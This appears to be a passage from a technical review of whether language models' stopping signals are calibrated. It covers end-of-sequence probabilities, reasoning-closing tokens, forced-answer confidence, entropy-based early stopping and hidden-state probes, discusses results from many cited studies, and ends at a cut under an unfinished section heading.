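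Suppose a model answers every question correctly in 30 of 50 attempts, and its wrong answers are scattered. Its most common answer is then always correct, but its confidence in that answer is only 60%, so it is underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern in school arithmetic, where the most common answer was almost always correct but often made up a modest share of the responses.

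Raising the probability of the most common answer would lower the loss here, but the model hasn't learned to do this in training. The proposed explanation is that this is hard to learn. The model would have to favour lines of reasoning that lead to its most common answer, but it can't predict that answer until it has done most of the reasoning.

### Can the model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a small adapter to each model. An adapter is a set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones. They used five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and all three response styles, for 15 combinations.

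For each school arithmetic question, the researchers sampled 50 responses from the original model and kept only the final answers, right or wrong. They then trained the adapter to produce those answers directly from the question. In the reasoning style, the adapter had to predict the answer that the reasoning would reach without writing the reasoning out. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured how far the adapter's distribution of answers was from the original model's.

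When the adapter's predictions were close, the original model was well calibrated. Prediction gaps and calibration errors were both large for the reasoning combinations and for the smallest model answering in sentences. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle a developer could use it to predict calibration on ungraded questions.

The evidence covers only 15 combinations on one set of questions, and most of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers. Some other difference between the two styles could produce the same pattern. The smallest model supports the theory, because it was hard to predict and miscalibrated even though it answered directly, but it is a single case.

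### What follows for control signals

None of these tests measured a control signal, so applying the argument to one is an inference. The argument is strongest for EOS in a base model. Stopping takes a single token, so the model can correct its probability without predicting the rest of the answer. If texts end less than 2% of the time where the model gives EOS a probability near 0.02, the network only needs to lower the EOS logit at those points. A base model's EOS probability should therefore be calibrated to the text if the training data marks where texts end and the loss includes those positions.

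The model should also be calibrated within any kind of text it can easily recognise. Nakkiran and colleagues outline an extension of their theorem to several collections of text, in which the permitted adjustments can also depend on the collection. If a model stopped too early in letters and too late in mathematical proofs, correcting each separately would lower the loss, so neither error should persist even if the two cancel out on average.

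Predictions about total length are less certain because the chance that a response will exceed 500 tokens depends on everything the model has yet to write, just as the final answer in step-by-step reasoning depends on steps the model hasn't yet written. The argument gives a reason to expect calibration only where the model can predict its own length in advance.

A token that closes a chain of reasoning has no such assurance once reinforcement learning has shaped it. Suppose that stopping at certain points is right 70% of the time, and training gives a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. A model that stops there with probability q earns an average reward of

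0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, so it favours stopping every time. A penalty for moving away from the earlier model may keep q below 1, but it doesn't draw q towards 0.7. If developers instead train the closing token by imitating written traces, the cross-entropy argument applies, but the model becomes calibrated to those traces.

An exit gate can lack this assurance for a different reason. Suppose developers average the prediction losses after each pass through the layers, weighted by the gate's exit probabilities. If the loss is 2.1 after the first pass and 2.0 after the second, the average is lowest when the gate never exits after the first. This training doesn't compare the gate's output with the frequency of any event, so the output need not match one. Developers can add loss terms that spread the exits out, but these don't provide a frequency to match either.

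The argument also implies calibration to the outcome only if the reference text records it. Kalai and Vempala (2023) show in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that models calibrated to text must state some falsehoods, even if everything in the training text is true. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from patterns in the data. In the later version by Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text.

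The same reasoning applies to the decision to abstain. A base model learns how often writers say "I don't know" in a given context, but the model may not know the same things the writers do. For example, people may confidently state a birthday that appears too rarely in the training data for the model to learn. A model calibrated to their text would state a date just as confidently.

### Where the argument weakens

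The theorem applies to the collection of text on which the loss can't be improved. Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that pre-training data is broad enough for models to behave as if they had trained on ordinary question sets, but they would not be surprised to find miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Control signals are often used in unfamiliar settings too. Web text contains many articles that end, but far fewer records of a software agent deciding whether to make another tool call, so there is less reason to expect calibration on the agent's decision.

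Rare events are another difficulty. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) trained a GPT-2 network on 1.5 million sentences and treated its output as an artificial language with known probabilities. They then trained new networks on a million sequences sampled from this language and compared the new networks' probabilities with the true ones. The new networks underestimated the probability of genuine sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed ones. More training data reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. These networks were small by current standards, and the study scored whole sequences, so it doesn't show how large the error in EOS would be.

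A large training set may contain billions of EOS tokens, so a general tendency to stop too early would have many chances to show up in the loss. Errors are more likely to remain in unusual contexts, where there are few endings to learn from and the errors add little to the loss. Predicting a stopping probability of 0.002 when the true value is 0.001 adds only 0.0003 nats per token to the expected loss. The question-answering test can't detect such errors, because 50 samples per question are too few to measure probabilities this small.

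The argument also applies only to text like the model's training data, and the model's own output can drift away from it. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) reported that the entropy of generated text, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token, rises sharply as the text gets longer. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same in base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Their loss on the human-written continuations stayed level or fell slightly, but their entropy on their own continuations rose well above it. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model occasionally picks a token it barely saw in training, which then disrupts the text that follows.

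A low training loss only weakly limits this drift. If ε is the model's divergence from the true distribution, the known bound on the gap between entropy and loss at step t is ε + √(εt). With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.11 nats at the first token, 1.01 at the hundredth and about 10 at the ten-thousandth. These are worst cases, but they show that accuracy on one token guarantees little about a long text.

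Cao and colleagues prove that an adjustment could remove the gap without raising the loss, given accurate predictions of how uncertain the rest of the text would be. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar condition for answers, where the correction also depends on predicting what the model will write later. Neither the 2019 paper nor Cao and colleagues measured EOS separately, so the drift could make models stop too early or too late.

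## Is the probability of ending a text calibrated?

Kumar and Sarawagi ran the most direct test in 2019, using reference translations and six publicly available translation models. Five were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The sixth was a Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models.

Weighted ECE ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 percentage points. Kumar and Sarawagi plotted EOS separately for four of the models, and it was much worse calibrated than the other tokens. In one English-to-German model, only 60% of the EOS predictions with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95 were correct. In the other 40%, the reference translation continued.

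The recurrent models gave EOS too much probability and the Transformer gave it too little. Label smoothing probably explains part of the difference. The Transformer's developers trained it towards a probability of 0.9 for the correct token and divided the other 0.1 among the rest of the vocabulary. The loss is then lowest when the model gives EOS a probability of 0.9 where the reference always ends, and about 0.45 where it ends half the time. But label smoothing lowers the probability of every likely token by about a tenth, so it doesn't explain why EOS was calibrated worse than other tokens.

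These results can be consistent with the argument that cross-entropy training should calibrate EOS, even though they seem to contradict it. The argument requires that no easy gain remains on new text, and translation models of that period usually went through the same sentence pairs many times. A small correction fitted after training made all six models better calibrated on test data, so easy gains did remain.

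### Correcting for coverage

A translation is usually complete once it has dealt with every part of the source sentence. Kumar and Sarawagi suspected that the models made too little use of this information. They measured it with the network's attention weights, which indicate how strongly each output token draws on each input token. An input token counts as covered once its accumulated weight exceeds 0.35, and the coverage c is the share of input tokens that are covered. The correction adds a term to the logit of EOS alone:

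log σ(w₁(c − w₂))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and w₁ and w₂ are fitted constants. Adding this term multiplies the odds of EOS by σ. For example, if w₁ is 20, w₂ is 0.8, and the model gives EOS a probability of 0.9, the correction lowers that probability to 0.14 when the translation has covered only 60% of the source. When the translation has covered the whole source, the probability stays at about 0.90.

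This term can only lower the probability of EOS, so it can't fix the Transformer's underestimates. A second step therefore rescales the logits of all tokens, using a temperature that depends on the token's probability and on how widely attention is spread. The two steps together reduced weighted ECE from 9.8 to 3.5 points in the worst model and from 2.9 to 1.7 in the Transformer. A single fixed temperature worked about as well for the recurrent models but raised the Transformer's error to 5.4. These figures cover all tokens, so they don't show how much calibration improved for EOS alone.

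The correction also reduced a known problem in beam search, a method that keeps several partial translations and looks for the most probable complete one. Widening the search often makes translations worse because it finds more candidates whose probabilities are too high. In the Transformer, widening the search from 4 candidates to 12 lowered BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with the reference translation, by 1.2 points before the correction and 0.4 after it.

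### Medical reports

A search of papers from 2025 onward found no reliability diagram for the EOS probability of a current large language model. The diagrams in Nakkiran and colleagues, for example, plot confidence in answers. Recent studies have measured other quantities related to stopping, often in models adapted to a narrow task.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, plotted the EOS probability around the point where radiologists ended their chest X-ray reports. They added small trainable units to LLaVA-Med, a medical model that reads images, and trained them on 1,000 reports from each of two collections. When the training loss left out EOS, the model gave it little probability near the true end. Including EOS produced a peak there, and giving it five times the weight of an ordinary token made the peak higher.

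A peak in the right place shows discrimination, but the height of the peak could still be wrong. The extra weight would in fact be expected to make it wrong. If reports end at a share s of some group of points, and EOS has weight w in the cross-entropy loss, the loss is lowest when the stopping probability is

p = ws / (ws + 1 − s)

With w = 5, training with this loss alone would multiply the odds of stopping by five, so a true share of 0.30 would give a stopping probability of 0.68. Wu and colleagues combined it with a second loss that trained the model to match another set of predictions, so the actual effect may have been smaller.

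They also compared the lengths of generated and reference reports. The results for CheXpert Plus, one of the two collections, show how little an average can reveal:

| Version of the model | Mean difference in words | Mean absolute difference | Within 5 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | −15.08 | 20.26 | 24.1% |
| EOS weight 1 | −11.01 | 18.74 | 27.5% |
| EOS weight 5 | +0.27 | 18.99 | 29.5% |

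Raising the weight from 1 to 5 almost eliminated the mean difference because reports that were too long cancelled out those that were too short. The typical report was still off by about 19 words. On the other collection, MIMIC-CXR, the same change cut the share of reports more than five words too long from 83% to 32%, but raised the share more than five words too short from 9% to 45%.

The heavier weight shortened the MIMIC-CXR reports, as the formula predicts, but lengthened the CheXpert Plus reports. It must therefore have changed where the model placed EOS as well as how much probability the model gave EOS overall.

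The differences in individual cases don't prove miscalibration either. Two radiologists may write reports of different lengths about the same image, and a calibrated model would reproduce that variation without matching any particular report. A reliability diagram of EOS probabilities would show whether the model is calibrated.

*TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue models for autism intervention, let models continue past the end of a reference reply and recorded the EOS probability at each further token. This probability was lower in a model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies than in one trained only to imitate good replies. The test can show that the EOS signal has weakened, but not what the probability should be, because no reference text continues past its own end.

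### Speech recognition

*When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (Kumar, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved "stopping calibration" in a speech recogniser, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers connected a speech encoder to a small Llama model and used synthetic recordings to adapt it to telephone calls about banking. They trained one version to imitate the correct transcripts. They trained another with reinforcement learning, in which the model produced four transcripts of each recording and training favoured those with fewer word errors.

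The version trained by imitation often kept writing after the speaker had finished, inserting about 25 extra words per 100 words of reference transcript. After reinforcement learning, that rate fell to 8, and ECE fell from 0.430 to 0.198 on the shortest recordings and from 0.174 to 0.080 on the longest.

That ECE covers confidence in all tokens, not just EOS. It can also fall without any change in confidence. If a model is 90% confident in its tokens and the share that is correct rises from 50% to 85%, ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.05. Removing wrong extra words could have had a similar effect here.

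Kumar and colleagues also plotted token confidence around the last word of the reference transcript. After that word, confidence stayed high in the version trained by imitation and dropped sharply in the version trained by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the second version was less sure of words nobody had spoken. But a model that knows when to stop should be confident in EOS at that point, and the plot doesn't separate confidence in EOS from confidence in further words.

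### Captions that stop early

An image captioning model can match its training text and still stop too soon for its users. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) studied three captioning models trained on short descriptions. On a test set whose reference captions averaged 136 words, the unmodified models wrote captions of about 10 to 12 words. They attribute this to a bias towards the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which appears in every training caption.

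EOS appears in every caption, but that alone doesn't make the model assign it too much probability, because the training captions did end early. The study didn't test whether the model was calibrated to those captions, and its results are consistent with perfect calibration to them.

Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva lowered the probability of EOS by further training the models on their own captions, without showing them any longer examples. One model's captions on a different test set grew from about 10 words to 29. They included more of the details in the reference captions, but also mentioned more things that weren't in the image. Forbidding EOS during generation produced 36-word captions that were much less coherent, with a GPT-4 coherence rating of 2.05 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for the retrained model and 3.12 for the original. Neither change to the stopping probability gave users more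 detail without some loss of accuracy or coherence.

### Several tokens that end a text

A test of EOS can also go wrong by tracking the wrong token. Many models have one token for the end of a document and another for the end of a chat message. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 at the points where generated answers ended. The two versions often differed in which end token was more probable. The base Qwen3 model put most of its stopping probability on the document-end token and gave the message-end token only about 10⁻¹¹. The post-trained model gave the message-end token the higher probability at the same points.

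If a program stops at either the document-end token or the message-end token, the probability of stopping is the sum of the two tokens' probabilities. Suppose a base model gives the document-end token 0.80 and the message-end token almost nothing, while its post-trained version gives them 0.01 and 0.85. The probability of stopping rises from about 0.80 to 0.86, but a tester who tracked only the document-end token would conclude that post-training had nearly eliminated stopping.

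The same mistake can damage a model during training. Yang and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates text and a teacher model scores each token. The score of a token v is

log p_teacher(v) − log p_student(v)

A positive score raises the token's probability in the student, and a negative score lowers it. In the example, when a base student ends an answer with its document-end token, the score is log 0.01 − log 0.80 = −4.4. Training therefore makes the student less likely to stop, even though the teacher is also likely to stop there. When the score is computed from the sums, it is log 0.86 − log 0.80 = +0.07.

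When the researchers used a post-trained Qwen3 model to teach a smaller base model mathematics, the student's probability for its own end token fell from about 0.8 to almost zero, and its answers grew until they hit the length limit. Setting the program to accept both end tokens didn't help, because the student almost never produced the other one. Summing the two tokens' probabilities in the training score prevented most of the growth in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. It helped less in Llama 3.2, where answers remained longer than the teacher's.

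A model's configuration file may not reveal the problem. The base and post-trained Gemma 3 models list the same two end tokens but favour different ones. Summing the end tokens' probabilities doesn't remove every failure. In K2-Horizon, the total stopping probability collapsed late in distillation even with the corrected score, and Yang and colleagues did not determine the cause.

The sum is correct only if the tokens have the same effect. In the gpt-oss format, for example, adding the probabilities of the end-of-answer and tool-call markers gives the chance that the program will pause, not that the answer is complete. Yang and colleagues tested single answers to math problems, and they warn that for this reason their correction could disrupt agents.

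### End tokens as a length signal

Masked diffusion models start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill them in any order, so they need a way to represent answers shorter than the space provided. Developers often pad short training answers with repeated EOS tokens. An EOS at position 300 then means that the answer ended at or before that position, so its probability is the cumulative probability that the answer has ended by then, not the probability that it ended exactly there.

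In *VoidPadding*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained such a model and recorded its EOS probabilities while the whole answer was still blank. At each position, the average probability closely matched both the share of padded training answers that had EOS there and the share of answers short enough to have ended by then. This is the clearest recent evidence that EOS probabilities can follow training data. But because it compares averages over many prompts, a model that ignored the prompt and always predicted the overall distribution of lengths could also pass the test.

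Even accurate probabilities of this kind can lead to very short answers. Suppose half of all training answers have at most 200 tokens, and half of those have at most 120. The program fills each position it selects with its most probable token. If it starts near the end of the blank space, it puts EOS in the positions after 200. Those EOS tokens limit the answer to 200 tokens, so EOS becomes the most probable token after position 120 as well. Each new block of EOS tokens makes a shorter answer more likely.

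Liu and colleagues proved that EOS spreads backwards in this way if the model's probabilities exactly match the padded data. They also observed it in LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. When LLaDA could fill any of 512 positions at any time, it answered only 28.4% of school arithmetic questions correctly. Forbidding EOS raised this to 70.7%, counting its first answer, so the model could solve many of the problems where it had been cutting its answers short.

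Their remedy is to pad with a separate token and use EOS only once, at the end of the answer. Accuracy stayed at about 78% with the same 512 positions. The padding token still carries information about length. If the model doesn't predict padding in the last positions, the program adds more space before generation starts.

Filling several positions at once causes another distortion, which *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) illustrates with a small example. Two positions each hold one of two words with equal probability, but the words differ in only, say, 1% of texts. The third position is EOS exactly when they differ. Suppose the model's probabilities are all correct. A program that uses them to fill the positions one at a time reaches EOS 1% of the time. A program that uses them to draw the first two words independently makes the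 words differ half the time, so it reaches EOS half the time.

Models that write in order can also carry information about length long before EOS becomes likely. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva describe earlier work in which Newman and colleagues (2020) trained models on sequences of nested brackets. Models trained without EOS could handle sequences up to ten times longer than those in training. The researchers' explanation was that these models lacked a hidden length counter that training with EOS creates.

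*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (Dräger, 2026) examined such a counter directly. Small recurrent networks learned to copy a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then emit EOS. Their internal states recorded how many symbols remained, in nearly the same form regardless of the original instruction. When Dräger shifted a state to the form for one fewer copy, the network stopped one copy early and got the whole output right in 94.4% of new sequences.

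In this task the instruction fixes the length, so the correct stopping probability is 0 at every step but the last. A low EOS probability therefore doesn't mean the network lacks information about when the text will end. The experiment doesn't show how well networks estimate the end when it is uncertain, which is what matters for calibration.

### Texts that never end

A model can give EOS a reasonable probability at every step and still never stop, because many programs choose only from the most probable tokens, and EOS may never be among them. Greedy decoding always picks the single most probable token, top-k sampling samples from the k most probable, and nucleus sampling samples from the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold.

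*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov et al., 2020) proves that this can happen by constructing a model that always ranks EOS last. The model's EOS probability never falls below a fixed positive value, so sampling at temperature 1 is certain to stop eventually. A decoding rule that excludes even the lowest-ranked token never stops. The proof shows only that such models exist, so the researchers also tested real ones. After they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, 37.9% of its greedy continuations reached the limit of 500 tokens. Greedy decoding from their smaller recurrent networks also produced texts that reached the limit, while sampling at temperature 1 always stopped in time.

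The simplest remedy is to keep EOS in the selection at every step. This works only for methods that sample, so Welleck and colleagues also designed a self-terminating model for greedy decoding. Its stopping probability at step t is

p_t = 1 − s₁s₂…s_t

where the network chooses each s but can't raise it above 1 − ε, for some small ε. The stopping probability therefore rises at every step and approaches 1. In GPT-2 this reduced the share of continuations that reached the limit to zero, but perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 20.92 to 27.25. That is an extra loss of 0.26 nats per token.

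A stopping probability that only rises is a poor fit for real text. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model*, give the example of two training texts, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." EOS should be fairly likely after "boy", but if a comma follows, its probability should fall sharply. They proposed a model with a rising minimum instead:

p_t = s_t + (1 − s_t)(1 − (1 − ε)^t)

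Because s_t can take any value between 0 and 1, the stopping probability can rise and fall above the minimum. In GPT-2, both this version and the ordinary one gave EOS more probability where a text could plausibly end, such as after a full stop. With ε at 0.00001, perplexity was 20.69, compared with 20.72 for the ordinary model. After 1,000 tokens, 23% of greedy continuations had not ended, compared with 27% for the ordinary model, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

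The guarantee makes long sampled texts rare. With that value of ε, the minimum stopping probability reaches about 1% at token 1,000, even in the middle of a sentence. Because a minimum applies at every token, fewer than 1% of texts sampled at temperature 1 can exceed 1,000 tokens, whatever the training data contains. Greedy decoding is guaranteed to stop only once the minimum exceeds one half, after about 69,000 tokens.

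## Do reasoning models signal correctly when they have thought enough?

Before ending its text, a reasoning model has to end its reasoning by emitting a closing token. Like EOS, this token has a probability at every step. Researchers test that probability by forcing the model to answer at successive points in a trace. If the answer is already right long before the model stops reasoning on its own, either the closing token's probability was too low at the earlier points or the extra reasoning did something the test doesn't capture.

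### How late models close

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that five open models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer. In an example from *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a model had the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before it stopped reasoning. More than half of the samples from each of the three models in that study contained unnecessary steps. One of the three was a further-trained version of another and did no better.

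Because a single forced answer can be right by luck, *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 answers after every line of reasoning. The share of correct answers often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10–20% of the token budget.

*ThinkBrake* estimates how much a perfect stopping rule could gain. It forced Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer at every sentence ending, then used the answer key to pick the best stopping point in hindsight. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points on average, with 72% fewer reasoning tokens. This overstates what any real rule could achieve, because picking with the answer key counts lucky guesses as successes. If each of 50 forced answers had an independent 2% chance of being right by luck, at least one would be right 64% of the time. But luck does not explain the whole gain. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (2025) used repeated sampling to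 estimate the chance of a correct answer at each point, and found that it was often high partway through responses that ended up wrong.

Later reasoning also corrects mistakes. In the study by Mo and colleagues, continuing past an apparently stable answer corrected far more answers than it made wrong. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) forced models to stop reasoning at random points and found that answers switched between right and wrong more often than sampling noise would explain. The average surplus of tokens therefore doesn't show which ones were unnecessary.

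*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) calls reasoning models "poorly calibrated", particularly on easy problems. Here, that means the number of tokens a model uses poorly matches the difficulty of the problem, which is a different question from whether a stopping probability matches a frequency.

### What the closing token's probability contains

The probability Qwen3-4B assigns to its closing token barely distinguishes points where it has settled on a correct answer from other points, with an AUROC of 0.532. Some of this weak signal reflects elapsed length. When Brown and colleagues compared only points at the same token count, the AUROC fell to 0.507. When they also limited the comparison to points where the current answer was already correct, it was 0.495, so the probability did not indicate which correct answers would last.

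Comparing the closing token's probability with those of its competitors gives more information. On Qwen3 models, *ThinkBrake* stops the reasoning when the closing token is at least 90% as probable as the most likely alternative. For Qwen3-32B, this cut reasoning tokens by 8% on six sets of mathematics and science questions and left average accuracy almost unchanged. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it cut them by 27%, but accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.7%. The best ratio for stopping also varies by model, and for Phi-4-Reasoning, another open model, it was only 8%.

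A rule based on the difference between the two probabilities did much worse. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 64.1% to 47.0% under this rule, but only to 62.6% under the ratio rule. This is probably because the difference is small whenever the model is unsure what to write next. If the leading token has probability 0.10 and the closing token 0.001, the difference is under 0.1, even though the model is 100 times more likely to write the leading token.

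Huang and colleagues argue that models do signal when to stop reasoning, but that ordinary sampling hides the signal. Their search kept several partial chains of reasoning, favouring those with the highest average log-probability per token. On 100 mathematics problems, it reached 92% accuracy with 2,213 reasoning tokens, while ordinary sampling reached 84% with 3,126. Once the token that ends reasoning appeared among the candidates, it tended to rank first.

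This shows that a model's more probable chains can be both shorter and better, but not that the stopping probability is right at a given point in a chain. Huang and colleagues note that the closing token can have a low probability at the end of a good short chain, which is why sampling tends to miss it.

### Is a high probability of "wait" a miscalibration?

Reasoning models often choose words that prolong the reasoning over the token that closes it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, studied 6,023 responses from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the 100 responses that used "wait" the most, the word appeared 492 times, with a mean probability of 0.88. They describe this as systematic overconfidence.

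The figure can't show that, because it covers only points where the model wrote "wait", and a model usually writes a word where its probability is high. Suppose a model gives "wait" a probability of 0.95 at 100 points and 0.01 at 900 others. It writes the word about 104 times, and the mean probability at those points is 0.87, compared with 0.10 over all 1,000. A perfectly calibrated model would produce both numbers. Choosing the most repetitive responses raises the figure further.

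(The counts are also hard to reconcile. Ding and colleagues report an average of 106 such reflective words per response, 37% of them "wait", which suggests about 39 per response. The 100 responses with the most should then contain thousands, not 492.)

A proper test would record the probability the model gives to "wait" at every point, including points where it wrote something else. To measure calibration to the text, the tester would compare these probabilities with how often "wait" appears in the traces the model learned to imitate. To measure calibration to the outcome, the tester would compare them with how often reconsidering at those points improves the answer.

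When Ding and colleagues lowered the probability of "wait" and seven similar words, accuracy on 500 competition problems stayed about the same at every difficulty level, and responses were about 1,000 tokens shorter. When they inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Inserting the word didn't add any new error to correct, so the rise looks like habitual repetition. But "wait" may cluster in the same way in the training traces, in which case the higher probability would be calibrated to that text.

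### Confidence in a forced answer

A forced answer also supplies a confidence score. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) adds the words "The final answer is" and an opening bracket, lets the model write up to 16 tokens, and takes the geometric mean of their probabilities. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the lowest token probability instead. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50, the geometric mean is 0.79, the minimum is 0.50, and the probability of the whole answer is 0.49.

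All of these numbers depend on the reasoning already written. If a trace wrongly gives 112 as the answer, the model will then assign 112 a probability near 1 because it follows from the text. The score may therefore measure how strongly the trace points to an answer rather than whether that answer is correct.

Nogueira and colleagues checked their score every 1,000 tokens on 30 competition problems, with 64 runs per problem. Average certainty kept rising towards 1 after accuracy had levelled off. With a threshold of 0.99, a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters got 46.6% of problems right, compared with 47.7% at the full budget of 32,000 tokens. The rule saved more than 1,000 tokens per run on average.

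The study also scored a version that abstained when certainty was below the threshold, and those scores show how well calibrated the certainty was. The model scored 13.98 out of 30 with no penalty for wrong answers and −0.78 with a penalty of one point per wrong answer, so it must have given about 14.0 right answers and 14.8 wrong ones per run, all with a certainty of at least 0.99. An answer had at most four tokens, so its total probability was at least 0.96, but only 49% of these answers were right. The same calculation for Phi-4-reasoning-plus gives 84%.

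The rule still worked because stopping at a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy when further reasoning would not have corrected it. If a signal saves tokens at equal accuracy and also beats a fixed token limit, it ranks stopping points usefully, but that doesn't necessarily mean its values are calibrated probabilities.

Qwen3 models are overconfident in forced answers too. The DEER method stops the reasoning when the model's confidence in a forced answer exceeds a threshold, and on Qwen3 it also requires the model to produce the closing token unprompted after that answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately, and confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy. The closing token seems more informative right after a stated answer than in the middle of the reasoning.

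Trial answers also use tokens. When Min and colleagues ran DEER on five sets of questions, it used 22% fewer tokens than full reasoning for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, but 31% more for a Nemotron model with 8 billion. Stopping when consecutive trial answers agreed reduced the Qwen3 model's accuracy from 81.7% to 23.2%. Min and colleagues instead prompt for a trial answer only once the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. Their method used 26% fewer tokens on average across five models without losing accuracy.

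### Entropy after a forced close

Wang and colleagues avoid writing out a trial answer. After each line of reasoning, they insert the closing token and compute the entropy of the single token that would come next:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

This entropy usually starts high, falls, and levels off at about the point where accuracy does. The rule tracks a running mean M and variance V,

M ← (1 − α)M + αH

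V ← (1 − α)V + α(H − M)²

with α around 0.2, and stops once V falls below a threshold. It saved 12–22% of tokens on two sets of mathematics problems without reducing accuracy.

The rule tests for stability, so it can stop reasoning when the entropy has settled at a high value and more reasoning isn't helping. That is sensible for saving computation, but neither H nor V is the probability of an event, so calibration doesn't apply to them without a fitted function that converts them to probabilities.

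The entropy also works as a stopping signal when a different model computes it. Wang and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide when a 70-billion-parameter model should stop, and a local 4-billion-parameter model to decide when Claude 3.7 should stop. The written reasoning therefore contains at least some of the relevant information.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) reports that both this entropy and forced-answer confidence tend to flatten once a chain is on track, which makes them less useful for stopping rules with statistical guarantees.

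### Entropy over the whole sequence

Another approach is to average the entropy of every token the model writes. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *THINK JUST ENOUGH*, gave models up to four rounds of 8,192 tokens. After the first round, they computed each token's entropy from its 20 most probable candidates and stopped the model if the mean was below the average for correct answers. They report savings of 25–50% with little or no loss of accuracy.

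They also claim that this signal emerges from advanced post-training. In three models that they class as reasoning models, correct answers had lower entropy than wrong ones, by 0.66 to 1.95 standard deviations. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had standard instruction training, the difference was 0.19 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

The fairest comparison uses the 198 graduate-level science questions that all four models answered. On these, the differences for the reasoning models were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.82. If the entropies are roughly normally distributed, those differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.70 to 0.72, and Llama's difference corresponds to about 0.55. The larger differences come from competition sets of only 30 problems each.

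The contrast is real, but its cause is unclear because Llama differs from the other models in architecture, pre-training data and developer as well as post-training. Sharma and Chopra tested no base model, although their abstract extends the claim to pre-trained models. One of their three reasoning models is also labelled instruction-tuned. They use "calibration" to mean that the two groups of answers have different average entropies, and they don't convert entropy into a probability or compare it with a frequency.

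*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* offers a closer comparison, using probes fitted to two descendants of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predicted correctness much better, and with lower calibration error, in the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning traces than in the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The reasoning version learned by imitating those traces, so the difference did not require reinforcement learning on the model itself. However, the experiment used fitted probes and didn't test sequence entropy.

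### Probes of hidden states

That study split each trace into chunks that each contained an intermediate answer, and trained a small network, or probe, to predict from the model's last-layer activations whether that answer was correct. Across six reasoning models and four sets of questions, 21 of the 24 probes had an ECE of 0.10 or less on new questions from the same set. Using one probe to decide when to stop reasoning saved up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy.

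The results changed when the researchers moved the probes to different questions. These are the scores on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, for probes of a distilled Llama model:

| Probe trained on | AUROC on AIME | ECE on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| School arithmetic | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.81 | 0.31 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles ranked the AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, but its ECE was three times as high. A stopping rule could still use the probe's ranking with a new threshold, but it could not treat the probe's probabilities as accurate.

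*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found the same pattern in a gpt-oss model. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions were close to perfectly calibrated on similar questions but overconfident on graduate-level science. However, *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found probes substantially better calibrated than verbalised confidence in two reasoning models.

### Training the decision to stop

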